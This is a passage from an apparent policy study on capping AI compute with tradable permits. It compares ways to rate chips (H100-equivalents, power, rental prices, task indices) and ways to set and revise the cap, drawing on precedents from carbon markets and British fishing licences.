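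Holliday says the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. During training, a chip has to keep intermediate results while it works backwards through the model, and then store the new weights. A chip that only runs a finished model doesn't have to do either. The new chips could also be designed to block any model that hadn't passed safety tests.

In the strictest version, the factory would build an approved model's weights into the chip, as Taalas does. Its HC1 chip uses 815 square millimetres of silicon for a model with 8 billion weights, so at the same density a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would fill 84 such chips. Mint's article says model-specific chips are unattractive today because companies replace their best models so often, but a pause on new models would remove that objection.

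Chips that are merely designed for inference offer much less assurance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and the Sohu as examples. It warns that some current inference chips could probably be repurposed for training without much effort, and cites someone who did so with Inferentia. Others may be too inflexible for training because they perform operations in a fixed order. The paper estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away. Some engineers are working in the opposite direction, as *Mutable Inference* (2026) is about designing inference chips that learn while in use.

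#### Whether reinforcement learning defeats the distinction

In reinforcement learning, the weights change after each round of attempts, and the next round should come from the new version of the model or one almost as recent. If an inference chip can load any weights, it can generate these attempts (the rollout), and the developer needs training chips only for the updates. That would cut the need for training chips by four-fifths in the earlier example with 80% rollout, and by more than 99% for AlphaGo Zero, which used that share of its computing to choose moves.

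This weakens one of the plan's main arguments. Fithian says cheating would be hard to hide because OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. But if four-fifths of a similar job could run on inference chips, a cheater would need to hide only about 20,000 training chips. The owner of the inference chips would not have to hide them if it could pass off the rollout as work for customers.

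A chip that runs only approved models, or has its weights built in, is a much better barrier to reinforcement learning. It can't load the updated weights, so after the first round its attempts would come from an outdated model. But *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 has memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how the main model behaves. A developer might get around this barrier by training only the adapter and reloading it after each update. Changing so few weights may limit what the model can learn, but a strict rule would have to cover adapters too.

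An approved model can also produce training data for a different model. In the earlier example of synthetic data, where a developer generated ten tokens for each one it kept, generation took 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. Inference-only chips could legally do that work, though the developer would still need training chips for the rest.

The distinction between training and inference chips can still work under reinforcement learning if it depends on whether the owner can load new weights, not only on whether the chip is slow at training. A permit scheme could therefore require training permits for every chip that accepts new weights, whatever its owner says it is doing, and cheaper inference permits for chips that don't. The regulator would then classify each chip once, at the factory, rather than every hour of its use. But hardly any of today's chips would qualify as inference-only, so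 for some years nearly every company would need training permits even to answer customers' questions.

### Power and silicon as proxies

A regulator could give up on rating chips and count the electricity they use, as Bornstein and Bedi's allowances do. If one permit covers the 700 watts of an H100, then

permits = power in watts / 700

If permits are based on power and a 700-watt H100 needs one, a 400-watt H20 needs 0.57 and a 1,400-watt B300 needs 2. Memory, links and arithmetic all use electricity, so all three count. The H20 still gets 2.1 times the H100's bandwidth per permit, but that is far less than the eight times it gets when permits count only arithmetic. Power also works for chips with no reliable data sheet, and the regulator can measure it by putting its own meter on the cable.

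The main weakness of a power permit is that it covers more computation as chips become more efficient. It covers 14% more 8-bit arithmetic on a B300 than on an H100. If the B300's owner can move its work to 4-bit arithmetic, the permit covers 3.4 times as many operations as on the H100. An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, so two of them use as much power as one H20. The HC1's 74-fold advantage over the H200 applies to a single user, and an H200 would normally serve many at once, but even a small part of that advantage would greatly loosen a power cap.

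Owners could also run their chips more slowly. In Nvidia's MLPerf tests, raising the H200's power by 43%, from 700 to 1,000 watts, increased its output by only about 12%. Up to a point, cutting a chip's power also reduces its output by a smaller percentage, so a company short of power permits could buy more chips, run each more slowly and get more computing from the same amount of power. If the meter covers the whole building, a site in a cold climate can also use less power for cooling and more for chips.

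*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a further problem, the difficulty of inferring what chips are doing from the power they draw. It cites work on stabilising the power draw of AI training centres. A site that smooths its demand to protect the grid also gives an inspector less evidence of what its chips are doing.

Silicon area is another possible proxy, and it works surprisingly well for the H20. The H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, so it would count as one H100 however much of its arithmetic Nvidia had disabled. The HC1 would also count as one, and the B300, which joins two large pieces of silicon, would count as about two. But area doesn't reflect transistor size, so each new manufacturing process would give companies more computing per permit.

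### What the compute futures measure

Financial exchanges have also had to define a unit of compute, and they have mostly avoided comparing different chips. CME Group (2026) plans one futures contract for the H100 and another for the B200. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip, and its value follows an index of hourly rental prices published by Silicon Data. One B200 price that people were betting on in 2026 was 5.91 dollars an hour, which comes to about 4,300 dollars a month.

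According to CME Group's earlier announcement, the indices track on-demand rental, in which customers rent chips without a long commitment. Neither announcement names a region, although in the earlier one Silicon Data's chief executive says prices can vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has made a deal with Ornn, another start-up that collects rental prices. Semafor reports that neither start-up can see the private contracts of the largest companies, such as Google and Meta. Both rely on smaller cloud companies' prices, which tend to move more sharply.

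The contracts don't appear to have started trading by the end of October 2026. CME had planned to launch on 5 October if the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had finished its review. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that approval wouldn't come in time. CME's chief executive had already complained about the long review because the betting exchange Kalshi was offering a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). On 29 October, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to a request for comments and that the exchanges were still preparing to launch.

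A regulator could rate chips by their rental prices, since customers pay for memory, links and good software as well as arithmetic. At the two sets of prices mentioned earlier, renting an H20 costs 35% to 40% as much as renting an H800. That ratio may reflect the H20's usefulness better than a rating of 0.15 does.

But prices also depend on scarcity. Semafor reports that the H100's rental price rose 63% in one month. If the H20's price had stayed the same, its price-based rating would have fallen from 0.40 to about 0.25, and its owners could have held 63% more of them under the same cap, though neither chip had changed. Large owners could also influence their own ratings by renting out a few chips cheaply, and some chips, such as those a company makes for its own use, may have no market price at all. A futures contract only has to follow the price its buyers and sellers worry about, but a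 cap has to limit what chips can do, whether or not anyone rents them.

### The designs compared

The table uses this section's example weights and prices. The bandwidth column shows the H20's bandwidth (1.19 times the H100's) divided by its rating, so a figure of 1 means a company gets the same bandwidth per permit from H20s as from H100s.

| Design | H20 rating | B300 rating | H20's bandwidth per permit | Who can check it | Main failure |
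|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e at 8 bits | 0.15 | 2.3 | 8.0 | Anyone with data sheets | Ignores memory and links |
| Weighted sum | 0.65 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Anyone with data sheets | No weights suit every use |
| Two caps | 0.15 and 1.19 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 1.0 | Anyone with data sheets | Bandwidth is hard to define for new designs |
| Task index, average | 0.20 | 2.3 | 5.9 | Anyone with the chip and good software | Specialised use |
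| Task index, best result | 0.95 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Anyone with the chip and good software | Makers can hide a chip's real speed |
| Separate permits | 0.15 training, 1.19 inference | 2.3 training, 2.4 inference | 1.0 for inference | Only someone who can see the work | Reinforcement learning is both |
| Power | 0.57 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Anyone with a meter on site | Loosens as chips improve |

The weighted sum looks the most practical for a market in which many companies trade permits to own or run chips. It is still a single number that anyone can calculate, and it limits how much a designer can gain from any one specification. The regulator could use the best result on a set of tasks as a backstop. It would test only chips with unusual designs, such as the HC1, and raise their ratings when the sum was clearly too low. That would limit the arguments about tuning to a few products.

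Two caps would suit an agreement between governments better. The United States and China could compare two totals without a busy market, and neither would have to accept the other's view of how much bandwidth should count. China, with its H20s, would want it to count for little, while the United States would want it to count for a lot.

If the aim is to stop one developer from building an exceptionally capable model, none of these hardware units can replace either a limit on each training run or chips that can't load new weights.

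## Issuing permits and revising the unit over time

Once a regulator has chosen a unit, it must decide how many permits to issue, who gets them and how long they stay valid. It must also revisit those decisions, because better software and new chips let firms do more with each permit every year.

### The size of the cap

Until a new regulator has reliable meter readings, it has to guess how much computing power firms would use without a cap. EU governments had to make a similar guess about carbon emissions in 2005, and they guessed too high. The first audited figures, in 2006, showed that emissions were lower than the number of allowances, and the carbon price roughly halved within weeks. Firms couldn't carry these allowances past 2007, so the price was close to zero by then.

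A recession later created another surplus, which reached about 2 billion allowances by the start of 2013, roughly a year's emissions from the sites the market covers. The EU postponed the sale of 900 million allowances planned for auction between 2014 and 2016. Under a rule in force since 2019, it also moves allowances from future auctions into a reserve when the surplus exceeds 833 million, and releases some when the surplus falls below 400 million.

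A compute regulator would more likely face a shortage of permits than a surplus. Europe's surplus lasted for years because emissions weren't growing much. If demand for computing grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent growth in 8-bit capacity, a cap set 10% too high would start to bind after about five weeks. At that rate, a cap equal to current use would, within a year, rule out more than 60% of the computing that firms would otherwise have done, and the permit price could rise very fast. The regulator could limit the rise by selling extra permits at a ceiling price, but total computing could then exceed the cap.

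### Auctions and free permits

As explained earlier, free permits discourage computing as much as auctioned ones, so the choice between them mainly determines who gets the money. A cap of 15 million H100e, about equal to the world's stock in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, would cover 131 billion H100e-hours a year. At $2 per H100e-hour, a year's permits would be worth $263 billion.

Giving permits away also requires a rule for dividing them, and firms will try to exploit it. Hatcher and Read's *The Allocation of Fishing Rights in UK Fisheries* describes how Britain used to divide its fishing quotas according to each boat's landings over the previous three years. Some fishermen reported catches from areas where they hadn't fished, to build up a claim to future quota. In 1999 the government fixed the shares permanently, using landings from 1994 to 1996. Nobody could inflate those figures any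 more, but the change penalised newcomers and anyone who had lost fishing time in those years.

Allocating compute permits based on past use would create the same temptation. Suppose firms learn that each will receive 0.7 permits a year for every H100e-hour it uses in the year before the scheme starts. Running an idle H100 for an extra hour in that year would cost perhaps 15 cents in electricity and earn $1.40 worth of permits in every later year. A baseline from several years earlier would prevent this but would leave the newest firms with fewer permits.

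Free rights are also hard to take back. Britain's fisheries minister acknowledged in 1999 that the quota attached to licences, which the government had given away, was worth more than a billion pounds. Some owners stopped going to sea and lived on the income from leasing their quota. Others in the industry called them "armchair fishermen". Auctioning permits avoids both the windfall and the argument over baselines.

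### When a cap beats a tax

Instead of issuing permits, the government could tax computing and let firms decide how much to do. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add about 6.5 cents to the cost of running an H100 for an hour. The standard way to choose between a tax and a cap comes from Weitzman's 1974 economics article *Prices vs. Quantities*. With perfect information, for every cap there is a tax that produces the same result, but the results differ when the regulator misjudges firms' costs.

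Suppose the regulator believes that firms should cut their computing by 100 million H100e-hours. It expects the last hour cut to cost firms $2 and prevent $2 of harm. Each further million hours of cuts raises the cost of cutting another hour by 1 cent. The regulator can impose the cut with a cap or tax computing at $2 an hour.

AI then turns out to be more useful than expected, so giving up each hour costs firms 50 cents more. Under the cap, they still cut 100 million hours, and the permit price rises to $2.50. Under the tax, they cut only 50 million, because paying the tax is cheaper than cutting more. Which result is worse depends on how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls.

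| Fall in benefit per extra million hours cut | Best cut (million hours) | Cut under the tax | Cut under the cap | Loss from the tax | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | 58 | 50 | 100 | $0.4 million | $10.4 million |
| 4 cents | 90 | 50 | 100 | $40 million | $2.5 million |

The losses are relative to the best cut. Weitzman's formula for the tax's expected advantage over the cap is

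Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of the last hour cut, and C″ is how fast that cost rises with further cuts. B″ is how fast the benefit of the last hour cut changes with further cuts, and it is negative because each further cut does less good. If σ is 50 cents, the formula gives +$10 million for the first row and −$37.5 million for the second, matching the differences in the table. The cap is better when the benefit of each further cut falls faster than its cost rises.

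Harm from electricity use probably grows fairly steadily with the amount of computing, which favours a tax. A cap is better suited to a danger that appears suddenly above some level, as in Weitzman's example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain point. But in AI, such a danger would more likely come from one very large training run, which calls for a limit on the size of each run.

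Weitzman's analysis of correlated errors gives a stronger reason to cap the total. If AI becomes unexpectedly powerful, giving up computing will cost firms more, but the computing may also be more dangerous. Suppose the benefit of each hour cut in the example also rises by 50 cents. The best cut is then still 100 million hours. The cap achieves this, while the tax achieves only half of it, even though AI has become more dangerous.

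Weitzman finds that taxes do better than fixed quotas for each producer when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those who can cut cheaply do most of the cutting. Tradable permits share that advantage. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a later extension of his article, shows that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones when the regulated activities aren't perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between them reflects their expected harm. Training one very large model is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for training ten smaller ones.

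The case for a cap also depends on the regulator being able to fix the quantity that matters. A compute cap fixes the number of H100e-hours, but firms keep getting more out of each hour.

### Why a permit buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers express these gains as growth in effective compute, the amount of computing older methods would have needed for the same result, but their estimates differ widely.

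*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose 2.83-fold a year. That estimate usually comes with a range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check that looks for later models matching an earlier one's capability with less training compute. The annual reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Short gaps between release dates can produce absurd rates. If a model needed a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the method would imply an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could also look very efficient, because the comparison would leave out the larger model's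 compute.

The table shows what happens if the cap stays the same for three years. The last column uses the earlier example of a run that needs 70 million H100e-hours today.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute after three years | H100e-hours for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 times | 23 times | 3.1 million |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.6 million |
| 6 times | 216 times | 320,000 |
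| 10 times | 1,000 times | 70,000 |

To keep effective compute constant at a threefold annual gain, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, from 100 million permits to about 4 million after three years. Owners would have to leave most of their existing chips idle. If the regulator did this and the true gain was sixfold, effective compute would still grow eightfold over three years. If it planned for a sixfold gain and the true one was threefold, effective compute would fall to an eighth over three years. A schedule fixed years in advance could be badly wrong in either direction, so the regulator would do better to set the cap each year using the latest evidence.

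The cap might itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress came from growth in computing, because some innovations help large runs far more than small ones. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so gains that depend on scale would look like steady progress. If that is right, a cap that kept runs from growing would also slow these gains. Small developers' efficiency would improve more slowly than the headline rate, and an annual cut based on that rate would be too harsh on them.

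### How long permits should last

A saved permit can support more training later. If the amount of training a permit supports triples each year, one used three years after the regulator issues it supports as much training as 27 would have at the start. A developer therefore has a reason to save permits even if it expects their price to stay flat.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports banking for pollutants that build up over time, but the danger from a single large training run doesn't build up that way. The regulator could discount saved training permits instead of making them expire every year, so that a permit saved for one year covered only a third of an H100e-hour. The developer in the earlier example, which saved permits for three years to use 100 million in the fourth, could then use only about 50 million.

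Permits that expire every year make it hard to plan a data centre, which takes years to build and pay off. Firms could instead hold long-lasting shares of a changing total, as with Britain's fishing quotas. Hatcher and Read explain that each quota unit originally allowed a catch of 100 kilograms of fish a year, which then rose or fell with the national quota. A compute regulator could sell 10 million shares of the annual cap. If it lowered the cap from 120 million permits to 40 million, each share would provide 4 permits a year instead of 12.

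Shares let the regulator tighten the cap without cancelling anyone's permits, but buyers may come to see them as property. According to the Scottish Government's *Consultation on the Recommendations from the Scottish Licensing Review Working Group*, ministers grant fishing licences at their discretion, not as a right. Hatcher and Read find the legal status of quota units "extremely weak", yet people paid high prices for them. A compute law would need to state from the start that shares carry no right to a fixed amount of computing.

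### When a chip's rating changes

Better training methods help the owners of most kinds of chips, so the regulator can respond by issuing fewer permits. But a new number format may help only one kind of chip, and the regulator then has to change how chips are rated relative to one another. This is called rebasing, and it benefits some owners at others' expense.

Suppose the market has a million H100s and a million B300s. At the 8-bit rating of 2.3, the B300s need 2.3 million permits, so the cap is 3.3 million. The regulator then decides that 4-bit training has become good enough to justify raising the B300's rating to 3.2, the corrected figure in the earlier example. The two million chips now need 4.2 million permits. If the regulator issues no more, owners have to switch off chips that account for about a fifth of the new total.

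If it instead gives every holder 27% more permits, the total is again enough for all the chips. But the H100 owners have about 270,000 more permits than they need, and the B300 owners are short by the same number. The H100 owners have made a profit without doing anything, at the B300 owners' expense.

### The weights in carbon-dioxide equivalents

Climate policy has used a composite unit, the tonne of carbon-dioxide equivalent, since the 1990s. To add up different greenhouse gases, governments multiply the tonnage of each by its global warming potential, which is the heating effect of one tonne of the gas over a set period divided by that of one tonne of carbon dioxide.

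Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within two decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 figures count a tonne of methane as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only 28 over 100 years. Governments usually use 100 years. A firm that cuts one tonne of methane and emits 28 more tonnes of carbon dioxide therefore has the same total, even though the swap causes less warming over the next 20 years and more in the distant future. Scientists can calculate the weight for each period, but choosing the period is a judgement, as it would be to decide whether a chip's rating should reflect training or inference.

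Methane's 100-year weight has also changed as the science improved, from 21 in the 1990s to 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. Countries with Kyoto Protocol targets used 21 for the period up to 2012 and 25 for the next, so the unit didn't change partway through a target period.

Some firms exploited the weights. Each tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants, counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could destroy the gas cheaply and sell credits for doing so, and some seem to have produced more of it in order to destroy it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

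The carbon dioxide equivalent leaves out soot and local air pollution, but it is much more robust than the H100-equivalent in one respect, because nobody can redesign methane to do more harm at the same weight.

### Engine power and hull size in British fishing boats

A closer precedent is the vessel capacity unit (VCU), with which Britain limited the size of its fishing fleet. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, has the government's announcement that fishermen could combine several boats' licences to license a bigger one. The new boat's capacity could be at most 90% of the old boats' combined capacity, by a formula that took account of size and engine power. A legal definition in *The Fishing Vessels (Decommissioning) Scheme 1993* (1993) uses the boat's length, breadth and power, and Hatcher and Read give the formula as

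VCUs = length × breadth + 0.45 × engine power

with length and breadth in metres and power in kilowatts. A boat 20 metres long and 6 metres wide with a 400-kilowatt engine has 120 + 180 = 300 VCUs. Its owner could transfer the licence to a more powerful boat of up to 270.

This is a weighted sum of the kind described earlier for chips. *Physical versus harvest-based measures of capacity* (Pascoe, 2001) compared VCUs with estimates of how much boats could catch. The unit was a reasonable guide for boats that towed their gear, such as trawlers, but possibly unsuitable for boats that used fixed nets and lines. Similarly, the H100-equivalent is a better measure for training than for generating text.

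The formula also left out the depth of the hull, so an owner could build a deeper boat with more room for fish without needing more VCUs. In 1996 the government banned any licence transfer that increased a boat's tonnage or engine power. Owners found it even easier to lie about engine power. An owner who declared 300 kilowatts instead of 400 for the boat above would need 45 fewer VCUs. Hatcher and Read, in *Fishing Rights and Structural Changes in the UK Fishing Industry*, report that many boats built after 1996 had under-declared engines.

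The government then required owners to register their engines' maximum continuous power. Owners who came forward had until the end of 2004 to buy the missing VCUs or permanently reduce the engine's power (Hansard, 1998). They also had to buy 20% more VCUs than they were missing, or 10% more if they acted before the end of 2001. According to Hansard (2002), owners had admitted to 50,400 kilowatts of undeclared power, about 5% of what the whole fleet had registered in 1998, but had bought VCUs for only 19,800 of those kilowatts by the end of 2001. A chipmaker could similarly sell a chip with part of its arithmetic disabled and switch it on later through software. A compute law would therefore have to rate what the hardware could do, not just its settings at registration.

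Other owners moved to a category with lighter rules. Boats of 10 metres or less faced few limits on their catch, and Hatcher and Read describe an "explosion" of small, powerful "rule beaters" that could often match the catch of much larger boats. Hansard's *Brown shrimp catch the Wash* (1998) records a minister answering questions about boats that had been shortened to under 10 metres. According to the Scottish Government, in 2005 the authorities stopped using VCUs to limit how far owners of small boats could combine licences, and limited engine power directly. Under the current guidance in *Get a fishing vessel licence*, owners of boats over 10 metres should match tonnage and engine power separately. Britain has therefore moved some way from a composite unit towards separate limits, which is similar to capping arithmetic and memory bandwidth separately.

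The penalty on transfers shrank the fleet. Between 1992 and 1996, 397 transfers and combinations removed 17% of the engine power on the licences involved. A compute regulator could likewise cancel a tenth of the permits in every trade, but this would be far too little to offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency, and it would discourage the trading that makes permits worthwhile.

Mistakes in the VCU formula also did less damage than mistakes in a compute unit could. Separate quotas limited how many tonnes of each important species the fleet could catch, so a boat with too few VCUs for its real power still couldn't legally exceed them. No comparable measure of AI capability exists to back up a compute cap. Chips are easier to rate than boats in one way, since every chip of one model shares a design, while an inspector may have to check each boat's engine separately.

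### Three ways to revise a rating

Under fixed vintages, each chip keeps the rating it had when its owner registered it. In the earlier example, existing B300s would stay at 2.3 and new ones would count as 3.2. Nobody would suffer a sudden loss, but two identical chips would need different numbers of permits. If permits cost 2 dollars per H100e-hour, an older B300 in constant use would save its owner nearly 16,000 dollars a year compared with a new one. Firms would rush to register chips before each revision and keep the underrated ones running as long as possible.

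The regulator could instead apply the new rating to every B300 and compensate the owners with 900,000 extra permits. This would protect companies that bought chips in good faith, but it would permanently add the extra computing power to the cap. It would also remove most of the risk of buying a chip that seemed underrated.

With scheduled revision, new ratings would apply to all chips on a date known in advance, and existing permits would expire the same day. Owners would bear the loss if their chips were re-rated, but they could consider that risk before buying. Britain took a similar approach to penalties on licence transfers, announcing in March 2001 that the existing penalties would end on 31 March 2003 (Hansard, 2001). The government refused to make exceptions for deals already in progress because it was giving two years' notice.

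Scheduled revision seems the best of the three for compute, but two years is too long. If efficiency tripled each year, firms could do nine times as much with each permit by the time a change took effect. Yearly revisions, announced six months ahead, would leave less time to exploit a mistake. The regulator would still need the power to re-rate an unusual chip immediately, and it should avoid long grace periods. Three-fifths of the engine power that British owners admitted to was still uncorrected 18 months later.
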